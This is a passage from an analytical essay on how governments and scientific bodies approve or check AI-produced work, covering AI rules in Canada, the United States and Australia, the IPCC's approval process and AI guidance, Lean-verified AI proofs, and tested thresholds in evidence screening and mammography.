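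Canada, by contrast, applies its directive to pilots that affect real clients, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. A pilot like Amsterdam's would therefore need a published impact assessment in Canada but might be exempt from the minimum practices in the United States.

Australia's procedure starts with a short assessment of each proposed use of AI. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Threshold assessment outcome* says that if every risk is low, the assessing officer may recommend going ahead without a full assessment. If any risk is medium or higher, the officer must complete a full assessment, change the project until all its risks are low, or abandon it. A second person, the approving officer, confirms that the analysis supports the recommendation and agrees on whether a full assessment is necessary. This separates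 the person who rates the risk from the one who accepts it, although both may work for an agency that wants the project to succeed.

### Simple rules and policy advice

The three sets of rules differ most in what they leave out:

| | Canada | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a person approves | The system, and each final decision at levels III and IV | The high-impact use | The proposed use |
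| Simple automation, such as Robodebt | Covered if it replaces or assists judgment | Excluded if people wrote all the rules | The procedure is for AI uses |
| Policy advice | Voluntary | Only if it meets the high-impact test | Not mentioned in the approval step |
| Numerical limit on errors | None | None | None in the approval step |

The American memo excludes systems that follow only human-written rules, so it would not cover a copy of Robodebt. Canada's guide includes rule-based systems but exempts those that merely automate calculations or apply clear legal criteria. Robodebt's averaging should not qualify for that exemption, though a department might argue that dividing by 26 is just a calculation. The averaging replaced a judgment about when someone had earned the money, and no law required the department to use it.

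Canada's percentages measure how much is at stake and how risky the system is, not how often it is wrong, so a level IV system could make fewer errors than a level I system. The American memo requires agencies to plan for stopping a high-impact system that doesn't perform "at an appropriate level", but doesn't define that level. Different programmes need different uncertainty limits, but each agency should have to publish its own before launch. Neither Canada's directive nor the American memo clearly requires this.

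These rules mostly don't cover policy advice. Canada's guide suggests that departments consider following the directive voluntarily for AI that supports policy decisions, and lists brainstorming and drafting documents as out of scope. The American definition could cover a brief on flood defences if it were a principal basis for a decision affecting public safety. But none of the 15 presumed categories mentions policy advice, and officials can usually say that a chatbot's draft was only one of many inputs.

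A later American memo, M-26-04, applies to all language models that agencies buy, including those that help write briefs. According to Fiddler AI's *What OMB M-26-04 Means for Federal Agencies Deploying AI*, contracts must require suppliers to follow principles of "truth-seeking" and ideological neutrality, and agencies had to update their purchasing policies by March 2026. These requirements apply to the product, so an agency can meet them without anyone checking a particular brief.

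This gap matters because a benefits system usually starts as a policy proposal. Suppose a chatbot had suggested income averaging in a ministerial brief and estimated the savings. None of the three governments' rules would clearly have required anyone to approve that brief. Canada's directive would probably have applied to the resulting system, but by then ministers might have announced the savings and counted them in the budget. The idea would have been easier to reject while it was still a proposal, if the person approving the brief had asked a lawyer whether the method was legal and compared 20 averaged incomes with real payslips.

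## Who may state a scientific consensus

A ministerial brief often relies on a claim about what scientists agree on. In the congestion example, the chatbot supported its advice with an "economic consensus". That phrase can mean that most sound studies support the same conclusion, which anyone can check by reading them. It can also mean that a group of people, sometimes including governments, have agreed on a statement and will stand by it.

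A summary of the literature is right if it matches what the studies found, whoever wrote it, but an agreement exists only if the parties made it. Suppose a chatbot and a conference of transport ministers both produce the sentence "Congestion charges reduce traffic at busy hours." The sentence is equally true in both cases. But if one of the ministers later dismisses the evidence, opponents can reply that he signed the conference's statement, whereas nobody signed the chatbot's.

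An AI system can write the summary and can also draft the agreement, as a mediator drafts a treaty, but the draft has no force until the parties accept it. It is harder to judge whether they would accept a machine's wording, and keep to it later, if they had not argued over it themselves.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a good test case because its procedure already has most of the parts of a release gate. Its authors state how uncertain their findings are, and its 195 member governments must approve the summary before publication.

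### Confidence and likelihood

IPCC authors rate findings on two scales. Confidence is a judgment about the evidence. Authors consider how good, plentiful and consistent it is and how far the studies agree, then choose one of five levels from "very low" to "very high". Likelihood is the probability of an outcome, and each term has a fixed range:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
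| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | Above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Both scales can apply to one finding. The panel's last full assessment estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the Earth by about 3°C, with a "likely" range of 2.5 to 4°C and "high confidence". This means the panel saw at least a 66% chance that the true figure lies in that range and considered the evidence for the estimate strong.

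Readers often don't take terms such as "very likely" as intended. In an experiment published in 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues showed people sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities the sentences conveyed. The answers were consistently too close to 50%. People took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than the authors meant, and "very unlikely" a higher one. Answers also varied widely, partly with people's politics and views on climate change. In 2014 Budescu and colleagues reported the same pattern in 25 samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages. When they printed the numerical range beside the words, people's answers came closer to the official meanings.

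Such misreadings can change decisions. Suppose a minister acts on a warning only if she thinks it is at least 80% likely to be right, and she takes "very likely" to mean 70%. She will ignore a "very likely" warning, even though the scientists meant at least 90%.

A chatbot that summarises the report can make this worse by shortening "very likely" to "likely", which lowers the minimum probability from 90% to 66% although the sentence sounds almost the same. But a chatbot could also print the percentages every time, the remedy that worked in Budescu's experiments.

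The IPCC sets no limit on uncertainty and can publish a low-confidence finding as long as it labels the finding that way. This is close to Jeffrey's proposal that scientists should report probabilities and let others decide what to do with them. Budescu's results are a problem for that proposal because people can't apply their own limits to probabilities they have misread.

### Review by experts, approval by governments

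The IPCC's *Workshop on Engaging Diverse Knowledge Systems, Workshop on Methods of Assessment* (2026), a background paper for two workshops in February 2026, describes how the IPCC produces a report over three to four years. Outside experts review the first full draft, and experts and governments review the second. Authors must answer every comment by accepting it or explaining why they don't. Two or three review editors per chapter check that the authors have considered the comments, and the IPCC later publishes the comments and answers.

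In the last cycle, the working group on cutting emissions received about 22,000 comments from experts, then another 32,000 from experts and governments. If each answer took five minutes, the authors would have needed 4,500 hours to answer them all.

Governments then accept or reject the full report, usually 2,000 to 3,000 pages, as a whole. They negotiate the much shorter Summary for Policymakers line by line, and have almost always reached a consensus. If they change the summary, the authors may adjust the full report slightly to match, which insiders call "trickle-back".

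The procedure separates two purposes of a sign-off by having expert reviewers look for errors and governments give the text political authority. In an ordinary ministry, one manager often has to do both in an afternoon.

### When approval weakens a finding

If every government has to agree, each of them can hold out for weaker wording. The economist Robert Stavins, who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation in the 2014 report, complained in an open letter that governments at the approval session in Berlin accepted his part of the summary only after removing about three-quarters of the text. He suggested that "Summary by Policymakers" might be a better title than "Summary for Policymakers". The full chapter kept the evidence, but ministers are more likely to read the summary.

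Readers of a cautious sentence therefore can't tell whether the evidence was weak or a government was reluctant. The summary may also be more cautious on subjects where governments press hardest, even if the evidence there is just as strong. *Mapping and quantifying engagement levels of governments in IPCC approval meetings* (Hermansen, 2026) used text analysis to study two topics from the last assessment, carbon management and nature-based solutions, and found that governments' engagement varied by topic. It didn't measure how the wording changed, so the link between engagement and caution remains a conjecture.

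Some governments want this control to reach beyond the summary. In March 2026 Saudi Arabia, supported by India, demanded the deletion of an annex about a workshop on tipping points, the thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly. The annex belonged to a progress report, which doesn't require government approval. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) reports that Saudi Arabia thought the workshop had bypassed the panel and the concept of tipping points was scientifically flawed. The chair, Jim Skea, answered that deleting the annex would reduce transparency. The panel moved on without formally taking note of the report.

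Disagreement can also delay the whole assessment. In October 2026 governments failed for the sixth time to agree when to publish the next reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Many want them in time for a UN review of climate action in 2028, while India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among those that want some published later. Supporters of a later date say developing countries need more time to review the drafts. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that a resumed session in December settled only the next year's budget.

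An AI summary would avoid all these quarrels because nobody has to agree to it, but that also means no government would have to stand by it.

### The rules for AI

The first product of the IPCC's current cycle will be a special report on cities, which governments are due to approve in Singapore in March 2027. The leaders of the IPCC's working groups and their support staff have written a guidance note on AI for the authors. Authors may use AI for tasks such as searching, translating and organising data if they document the use and verify the results. They may not use it to write assessment text, draw scientific conclusions, create summaries or develop figures. A seven-page table colour-codes specific uses as permitted, permitted with caution or prohibited.

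Each chapter team must declare its AI use on a form, and support staff check all the authors' submissions for AI use and plagiarism. These checks depend on accurate detection software and honest authors. The software may miss AI use if an author has a chatbot draft a paragraph and then rewrites every sentence.

The ban on AI-written text is useful even though thousands of comments and a meeting of governments follow the drafting, because reviewers who self-nominate may not cover every page and governments don't negotiate the full report line by line. The IPCC paper asks how the panel can stop authors from accepting AI outputs by default when they are short of time. The ban prevents this automation bias at the drafting stage, but authors also lose drafts that might have been better than their own.

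For the seventh edition of its *Global Environment Outlook*, the UN Environment Programme required experts to draft all text, research and graphics themselves and excluded AI-generated text. Any other use of generative AI needed the programme's prior approval and had to be disclosed in the publication. Approval therefore applied to uses of AI rather than to individual outputs. The programme also advised limiting video and audio recordings of the experts, in case someone used the recordings to create avatars impersonating them.

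Cochrane, medicine's best-known producer of systematic reviews, is more permissive. In November 2025 it issued a joint statement with three other evidence bodies (the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence). The statement allows reviewers to use AI under human oversight if they can show that it doesn't compromise the rigour of the review. Reviewers remain responsible for the result and must report any AI that makes or suggests judgments.

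The difference makes sense if the bodies are producing different kinds of consensus. A systematic review summarises the studies on a narrow question, using methods the reviewers set out in advance. Another team can repeat it, and researchers can test whether automated reviews are accurate enough. An IPCC summary must also be accurate, but unlike a systematic review, it needs governments to accept it.

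The IPCC's member governments have not agreed on a general rule for AI. At the March 2026 meeting, Kenya, Belgium, India and Brazil called for guidelines. Russia said authors should not treat AI as an authoritative source, and Iraq stressed the time it could save. The panel's legal officer suggested that changing guidance or practice would be enough, without amending the formal procedures. But AI was one of twelve topics in a wider review of those procedures, and the panel deferred the whole review to future sessions, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports.

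The University of Reading, which hosted the two February workshops, says they produced recommendations for the panel, authors, researchers and funders to consider. These recommendations are not binding in themselves. In June, the IPCC (2026) published the report on the workshop about Indigenous and other knowledge, with a warning not to infer any endorsement by the panel. The leaders of the cities report planned to adopt the AI workshop's recommendations as far as possible, so the first binding effects may come from these leaders rather than the governments.

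### Can a model rate the evidence?

A table in the background paper lists things that AI cannot do. One entry is that "AI cannot assign confidence or likelihood ratings", because these require human judgment about the quality of the evidence, the mechanisms behind it and expert knowledge that may not yet be published. The paper says that such limits come from the architecture of AI systems, so incremental improvements will not remove them.

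A language model can assign a confidence rating to any finding, so the useful question is how accurate its ratings are. In 2023, Romain Lacombe and colleagues tested this by asking language models which of four confidence levels the IPCC had given each of about 8,000 statements in its latest reports. The models were right at most 47% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They were overconfident about statements that the IPCC had rated low or medium.

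That test is a poor guide to what a current model could do if given the evidence, because the models tested were much weaker than today's and saw only the statements, not the studies behind them. A climate scientist who had to guess the rating from one sentence would make mistakes too. The test also used the authors' rating as the right answer, although another team of experts might have chosen a different one, just as the pathologists in Douglas's example counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides.

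A fairer test would give a model and two independent teams of experts the same studies and hide the official ratings from them. If the model agreed with each team about as often as the teams agreed with each other, the claim that a model cannot assign these ratings would be hard to defend. For likelihood ratings, the panel could also compare forecasts with what happened, as the National Hurricane Center does, although many climate forecasts can't be checked for decades. Confidence ratings cannot be checked this way, so agreement among careful experts may be the best standard available.

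More explicit rules would help both people and models. The background paper describes GRADE, a method from medicine that asks reviewers to examine five possible weaknesses in a body of evidence, such as bias or inconsistent results. A model that had to judge each of the five would give experts a record they could check, which a bare rating of "medium confidence" does not provide.

Unpublished knowledge can make an expert's rating more accurate, but it also makes the rating harder to verify. For example, an expert may know that three laboratories have failed to replicate an influential result but haven't published yet. This is a good reason to lower the rating, but readers can't examine that evidence as they can the cited studies.

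According to another entry in the table, a model trained on literature from before 2020 cannot meaningfully assess climate phenomena first observed in 2024 or 2025. But the same paper describes systems that retrieve documents before answering, which lets a model use new studies as well as its training data. The model may still misinterpret those studies, but tests can measure that risk.

The entry is easier to defend as a claim about authority. When authors assign "high confidence", they put their reputations behind the rating and have to defend it before governments. A model has no reputation to lose in that sense, and better models wouldn't change this. The IPCC could therefore let a model propose ratings and ask the authors to explain any large differences from the ratings they had already chosen, while leaving the final decision to them.

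### Does arguing over the text create its authority?

The strongest case for leaving the work to people comes from Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, in *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence*. Their argument has four steps:

1. The IPCC's task is to produce an account of climate science that is scientifically sound and that governments accept as legitimate.
2. That legitimacy comes partly from the process, in which hundreds of researchers reason together and governments then negotiate the summary with some of them.
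3. AI could produce a good synthesis without this process.
4. So it could improve the text and still weaken the authority that makes the text useful.

They support the second step by pointing out that negotiators at UN climate talks don't usually dispute the approved summaries' account of climate change. This is valuable because talks about cutting emissions would make no progress if every country relied on its own science.

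But approval alone might explain why governments stand by a summary. A government that has approved a sentence finds it awkward to reject that sentence a year later, whether or not researchers spent years discussing it beforehand. Governments could also argue for a week over an AI-drafted summary, and so deliberate as much as they do now. The argument is therefore a stronger reason to keep the approval session than to keep human drafting.

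Human drafting also gives authors an understanding of the evidence that a finished text can't replace, however good it is. During the approval session, a delegate may ask why a sentence uses "likely" and not "very likely". An author who has weighed the studies can answer, but one who only checked a chatbot's draft may not be able to. Afterwards, several hundred authors can use that understanding to advise their own governments.

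These arguments are reasonable, but nobody has tested them by giving governments an AI-drafted summary. Their proponents also have close ties to the assessment process. One of them, Oliver Geden, is a vice-chair of an IPCC working group and helped plan the workshop on methods. He therefore knows first-hand how authors work, and may have a stake in preserving their current methods.

### More papers than anyone can read

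The volume of climate literature doubles roughly every five to six years, according to the IPCC paper. Each year now brings about as many new studies as the first four assessments covered in total. If a report takes *t* years and the literature doubles every *T* years, the share of papers on publication day that are newer than the start of the project is

1 − 2^(−*t*/*T*).

For a report that takes three to four years, this is between 29% and 43%. Authors add some of the new papers as they work, but the literature they are summarising keeps growing.

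The last cycle's reports had about 60,000 references and more than 700 authors, or roughly 85 references per author. Over a seven-year cycle, the literature grows by a factor of 2.2 to 2.6. To cite the same share of it, each of the current cycle's 664 authors and review editors would need to handle 200 to 240 references and read many more papers to choose them.

A rule that keeps AI out of the work altogether would preserve the agreement but make the summary worse. People who can't read everything have to select which studies to read, and according to the background paper, traditional literature reviews often don't explain how the studies were selected. The great majority of IPCC references are in English. Studies from poorer countries in other languages are easy to miss, and an AI search could find them.

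A rule against AI-assisted writing also burdens some authors more than others. Buck and colleagues cite a survey in which non-native English speakers needed 91% more time to read papers in English and 51% more to write them. They warn that strict limits on AI could look like one more barrier to scientists from developing countries. But the best AI tools may be too expensive for those same scientists.

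The obvious compromise is to let AI find and sort the studies while people judge them and agree on the conclusions, but authors can't judge a paper they never see. Suppose a tool screens 50,000 papers for every chapter and rejects 40,000. If it tends to reject studies of African farming, all the chapters will have the same gap. Authors could check a random sample of the rejected papers, as Oregon's reviewers may do with scanned pages. But even if they read 300 and found none that belonged in the report, the tool could plausibly have wrongly rejected nearly 400. A sample drawn only from rejected papers about Africa would be better at detecting this fault.

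The background paper asks whether "bad actors" could manipulate AI screening to promote poor papers or suppress important ones. Human readers can be fooled too, but a trick that works on a shared tool affects every chapter at once.

### Rival assessments

People outside the IPCC can use AI on the same literature without following any of the IPCC's rules. Buck and colleagues describe four imagined futures, as thought experiments rather than predictions. The futures differ in how much people trust AI and how much of the work it does by itself.

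In the first future, people accept AI agents that continually search the literature and update draft chapters, so a report that takes years seems obsolete. In the second, people still direct the work but regard AI as a better judge of the truth than human experts. In the third, people distrust AI and use it sparingly, authors struggle with a flood of papers, and work done by people becomes a premium product. There are already small signs of this. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary of the 63rd Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2025) says that its writers did not use generative AI. In the last, automation is widespread and the public turns against it, so any use of AI damages a report's credibility.

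The most direct threat to an agreed consensus appears in the second future, where groups with political or scientific agendas produce "shadow versions" of IPCC reports from the same studies and claim that theirs are more complete. They release some during the review so they can later say that the IPCC ignored better analysis. Readers choose the version that suits them. The IPCC then finds it hard to keep restricting AI, because people expect it to respond to the rival reports.

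Groups can produce rival assessments without AI. The Heartland Institute, an American think tank that disputes mainstream climate science, published a long one in 2009, and governments went on using the IPCC's. AI makes such reports much cheaper to produce and probably more convincing. It could also overload the IPCC's review process. IPCC authors must answer every comment, so a group that submitted 50,000 AI-written comments could take up thousands of hours of their time unless the IPCC screened them out.

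A rival assessment can also be right. If an AI-written version shows that a chapter overlooked forty good studies, the authors should want to know, whatever the motives behind it. Buck and colleagues ask whether each chapter team should create its own shadow version and explain where its judgment differs, though they worry that this would be demanding and demoralising. Critics could also use AI to compare the approved summary with the full report. That would help with the problem Stavins described, because readers could see where governments had softened the authors' findings.

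Chatbots can break up a consensus without anyone intending it. Two officials who ask about melting permafrost may get slightly different answers drawn from the same IPCC report, and each may take theirs to the same negotiation. Buck and colleagues point out that setting a chatbot to give identical answers every time doesn't solve this, because it may then repeat the same misinterpretation to everyone. They think an official chatbot that reproduces paragraphs word for word would be technically straightforward to build.

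A government chatbot could follow a similar rule. When a body such as the IPCC has approved a statement, the chatbot would quote it exactly, with its date, its likelihood rating and the percentages that rating stands for. It would list newer studies separately and label its summary of them as its own. Readers would then know which sentences governments had agreed to and which the chatbot had written.

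For most policy questions, no panel of governments has negotiated a statement of the scientific consensus. None exists for congestion pricing, for example, and it would be unreasonable to make a city wait four years for one before acting. An official who reads in a chatbot's answer that an "economic consensus" supports congestion pricing should therefore ask it which studies support the claim, how many studies found otherwise, and whether any were done in a city like hers.

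## Checks that do not need a person to read every output

Until recently, mathematicians accepted a proof by having experts read it and raise any objections, much as climate scientists agree on a finding. AI systems now write proofs faster than experts can read them, so a computer checks many of them instead. Medicine also uses AI in ways that don't require people to read everything twice, or even once. Whether such checks could replace a person's sign-off on a ministerial brief depends on what each check guarantees.

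### Proofs checked by a computer

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. Authors write their definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof as code, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The kernel applies the same check whether a professor or a chatbot wrote the code, and it is unaffected by a confident tone, which can sway a human reviewer.

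On 23 November 2026 Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture about how hard certain calculations are. An internal Claude model found the proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean code, according to *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026). No mathematician had checked the proof by hand when it was published. Another proof from the same month, of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with prime numbers, runs to 17.4 million lines, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026). Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 20 months.

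VP ≠ VNP concerns two quantities that can be calculated from a square table of numbers. If the top row is *a*, *b* and the bottom row is *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables, both are sums of the same products, except that half of the determinant's products have a minus sign. Computers can calculate the determinant quickly. VP ≠ VNP states that no method using only additions and multiplications is similarly quick for the permanent.

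*VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, explains the result. Computing the permanent of a large table with *n* rows takes at least 2^(ε(log *n*)^(4/3)) steps, where ε is some positive constant. A quick method would take at most *n*^*k* steps, or 2^(*k* log *n*), for some fixed *k*. The minimum exceeds this once ε(log *n*)^(1/3) is larger than *k*, which eventually happens however large *k* is. According to Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), OpenAI published its own proof later the same day, with a slightly lower minimum.

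If the kernel works properly, a Lean certificate guarantees that the theorem in the code follows from the axioms. Aaronson considers this a much higher standard than journals normally require.

### What Lean leaves to people

The kernel can have faults too. Xena, a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, acknowledges in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that could let it accept an invalid proof. The post argues that AI-written Lean code is valuable evidence only after someone has run tests on it. In many cases, including a large batch of proofs from OpenAI, nobody had yet run such tests systematically.

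A more common worry is that the code may state the wrong theorem. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) considers this a bigger issue than bugs in Lean. Suppose a mistake in a definition requires numbers to be both greater than 2 and less than 2. No such numbers exist, so any claim about all of them is true, and Lean would correctly certify a worthless theorem. Only someone who knows the subject is likely to notice, but they have to check only the definitions and the theorem statement, which are usually a small part of the code.

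The paper in ordinary English may also differ from the code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that when an AI translates a proof into Lean, the certificate doesn't guarantee that the original proof is correct. Aaronson is impatient with critics who call a proof fallacious because its Lean version differs slightly from the paper. Both sides can be right, because if the Lean statement is the intended one, the theorem is true even if the paper contains a mistake. But a mathematician who uses the paper's method elsewhere may copy the mistake.

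People can also misunderstand what a correct theorem implies. In November 2026 a start-up using an internal Claude model proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture concerns polynomials that take many yes-or-no inputs and always give a value between 0 and 1. Roughly, if the value varies noticeably, at least one input must noticeably influence it. According to *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026), the proof shows that this influence is at least about 1/*d*⁶ for a polynomial of degree *d*.

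This limits what quantum computers can do, because such polynomials describe how likely a quantum computer is to answer "yes". An ordinary computer can imitate the quantum one by reading the most influential input, then the most influential of the rest, until the remaining inputs hardly matter. So for yes-or-no questions about random data, a quantum computer usually can't find the answer with vastly fewer readings than an ordinary one.

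A computer scientist with 137,000 followers on X announced that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". Aaronson replied that the theorem rules out only one kind of speed-up, which he and his co-author had already conjectured didn't exist. The theorem doesn't affect the quantum method for factoring large numbers, which threatens much of today's encryption. If an adviser had used the announcement to argue that a government could stop preparing for quantum code-breaking, the brief would have been dangerously wrong despite citing a certified theorem.

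Explaining a proof is a separate job from verifying it. In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) worked through the AI's argument and presented it in four main steps. They accepted a weaker numerical result than the original to make the key ideas clearer.

### How mathematicians want AI results released

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematics papers (722 by Xena's count). About 45% came with Lean code. Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. Three out of roughly 400 unformalised papers would be a very low error rate, but it includes only the mistakes found in the first five weeks, when few people had read the papers closely.

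Many mathematicians complained that the papers were unreadable. One of the papers proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years on the conjecture, told her husband, Scott Aaronson, that the paper was impossible to read without AI help and that its citations were often irrelevant (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). By the end of October, she had studied the proof with several colleagues and one of OpenAI's models and was giving talks to explain it (Aaronson, 2026, *Podcast about the Topic*).

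The nine mathematicians of the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) had published recommendations a week before the release. According to Hairer's *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026), the group formed because of OpenAI's response to a critical statement from mathematicians, but its members are unpaid and independent of the AI companies. The group surveyed mathematicians and received over 600 replies.

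AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) starts from the norm that authors should understand their argument, verify it and take full responsibility for it. For results that nobody yet understands, it asks companies to:

- credit earlier work that contains related ideas, and rewrite each proof in the style of a normal paper
- put the papers in a repository that no AI company controls
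- publish the model's name, the prompts, the time taken and the estimated cost
- formalise proofs as far as possible, and state clearly what remains unformalised
- report how many problems of similar difficulty the model failed to solve
- help fund the work of understanding the results.

AGMAI recommends that companies release significant results as soon as possible, with enough information for others to examine them, and doesn't ask companies to wait until someone understands the results. This is probably the right choice in mathematics, where a false theorem rarely hurts anyone before an expert finds the mistake, but a false claim in a pension brief might hurt people before then.

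Asking for failures would be useful in government too. According to Aaronson, OpenAI tried its model on about 4,000 problems and solved roughly 10%. A supplier that shows a ministry 20 excellent briefs should likewise have to say how many the model wrote in total.

Anthropic used something closer to a release gate for one set of results. Its model supplied the crucial idea for faster solutions to two well-known computing problems. Before making the work public, the company paid two researchers to write it up in a form people could follow. Readers got a better paper, but, as Aaronson points out, this method lets a private company choose which mathematicians explain its results. A government that let suppliers choose their own reviewers would have the same problem.

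Human proofs were often hard to read as well. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student checking every step of a famous manuscript, but when his adviser asked for the intuition behind the proof, he "had nothing". He also admits he gave up on fully understanding some major theorems and trusted the authors and other readers. So even before AI, most mathematicians relied on results they hadn't checked themselves.

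Readers could still ask the author. A summit of 32 mathematicians at Harvard in October concluded that authors must take responsibility for a paper's claims, and that neither formal nor AI-based checking replaces this, according to Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026). This is the accountability argument again, but in mathematics it no longer depends on catching errors. Anthropic's VP ≠ VNP paper names Claude as its only author, so no human author has taken that responsibility.

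Most policy advice can't be formally proved. "A road charge will cut traffic by 15 to 25 per cent" doesn't follow from any axioms. It would be valuable for a government to use Lean to verify that its benefits software follows a written rule exactly, but somebody would still have to check the rule. For example, Lean would have verified the arithmetic in Australia's Robodebt scheme even though the rule for calculating debts was flawed.

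### Thresholds tested on known answers

When a system's outputs can't be proved correct, a government can still test it on cases whose answers the government already knows. Cochrane allows AI in its reviews as long as the reviewers stay responsible. One of its tools scores how likely a bibliographic record is to describe a randomised trial, and people read only the records that score above a threshold.

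James Thomas and colleagues (2021) describe in *Machine learning reduced workload with minimal risk of missing studies* how they set this threshold. They trained the tool on about 280,000 labelled records, then used a separate set of about 49,000 to find a threshold that would keep 99% of the trials. When they tested the tool on 44,007 trials that Cochrane reviews had already included, it missed 224, or 0.5%.

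The threshold misses so few trials because it also lets through many records that are not trials. Only about 8% of the records that passed it in the separate set were trials. That set contained 1,587 trials, so people would still have had to read nearly 20,000 records. This is sensible if missing a trial does more harm than reading a dozen irrelevant abstracts.

The 99.5% is an average over the trials tested, and the tool missed older records more often than recent ones. A review of a treatment that researchers mostly studied in the 1970s would therefore be more likely to miss trials than the average suggests. The tool also can't assess the quality of a trial.

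Newer systems do more of the work. Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, tested otto-SR, which uses language models to select studies and extract their data:

| Measure | otto-SR | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant studies kept | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Irrelevant studies rejected | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Data extracted correctly | 93.1% | 79.7% |

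The system also repeated and updated 12 Cochrane reviews in two days. It typically found two eligible studies per review that the original authors had probably missed. After the update, a result became statistically significant in two reviews and lost significance in another.

Based on these figures, requiring people to repeat the selection would add cost and might make the review worse if they could overrule the system. But the figures cover only selection and extraction. Someone still has to choose the question, decide which outcomes matter to patients and judge whether the trials were sound. The missed studies also show that the human "right answers" used to test such systems contain errors, so some outputs marked as mistakes may be correct.

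A ministry could use the same approach to search for evidence on road charges. It would need studies that experts had already sorted, and it would have to set the threshold before seeing which studies supported the minister's position.

### Letting a score decide how many people read

A Swedish trial used an AI risk score to decide which mammograms needed a second human reader. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard procedure or to one where an AI system first scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could also see the AI's results.

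*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports full results showing that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the standard procedure, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though this difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, from two readings per scan to about 1.1.

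Every scan still had a human reader, so the trial supports removing the second reader from most scans but not removing both. It also measured how well the whole procedure works, which is what a release gate should measure. Some radiologists probably followed the AI when it was wrong, as in the experiments with falsified ratings, but radiologists and the AI together still found more cancers.

A ministry could use a risk score to send routine briefs to one reader and risky ones to two, but it would be hard to know whether the score works. In cancer screening, a biopsy shows whether a suspicious scan was cancer, and a cancer that appears before the next screening may reveal a miss. The ministry has no comparable test to show that a recommendation to introduce a road charge was wrong.

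A ministry could still run a smaller version of the trial by randomly assigning 1,000 briefs to the old or new procedure and counting the factual errors that a separate team finds in each group. That would test whether the score finds briefs with wrong numbers or misquoted studies, but not whether it finds briefs that leave out the best option.

### Samples and automatic checks

The British government's tool Consult sorts written responses to public consultations into themes. In its first live trial, on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures, officials also analysed the roughly 2,000 responses by hand. The government reported in 2025 that the two sets of results were nearly identical.

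Similar totals can hide mistakes that cancel out. Suppose the tool puts 50 responses about cost under "safety" and 50 about safety under "cost". Both totals stay the same, although 100 responses are in the wrong category. This doesn't matter to a minister who only wants to know which concern is most common, but it matters to an official who wants to read everything people wrote about safety.

For later consultations, officials could check a sample instead of repeating the whole analysis. A purely random sample may miss small groups. If 200 of 50,000 responses come from wheelchair users, a sample of 300 will contain about one of them. Officials should draw a separate sample from any group whose views the tool might misread. They should also have two people sort the same responses independently, and judge the tool's sorting against theirs.

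References are easier to check automatically. Software can look up each title or identifier in a public registry, compare the authors, journal and year, and flag anything that doesn't match. It can check every reference in every report, so sampling is unnecessary. This would probably have flagged the invented studies that embarrassed several governments.

But a registry shows only that a study exists, not whether it supports the sentence that cites it. The registry may also lack old books, government reports and papers from small foreign journals. If a department rejected every reference the software couldn't find, it would push its staff towards well-indexed English-language research. A person should look at the flagged references before anyone deletes them.

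### When one AI checks another

Software that checks whether a cited study supports a claim has to interpret both, and the obvious tool for that is another language model. A second model can read every brief in full without tiring. The main objection is that it may share the first model's errors.

Aaronson's early impression was that the Anthropic and OpenAI proofs of VP ≠ VNP used similar techniques, each compressing the problem and then finishing with the same classic type of argument. Models that work similarly may also make similar mistakes, so their agreement would have been weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated mathematicians. The similarity didn't matter in this case because each proof had its own Lean certificate.

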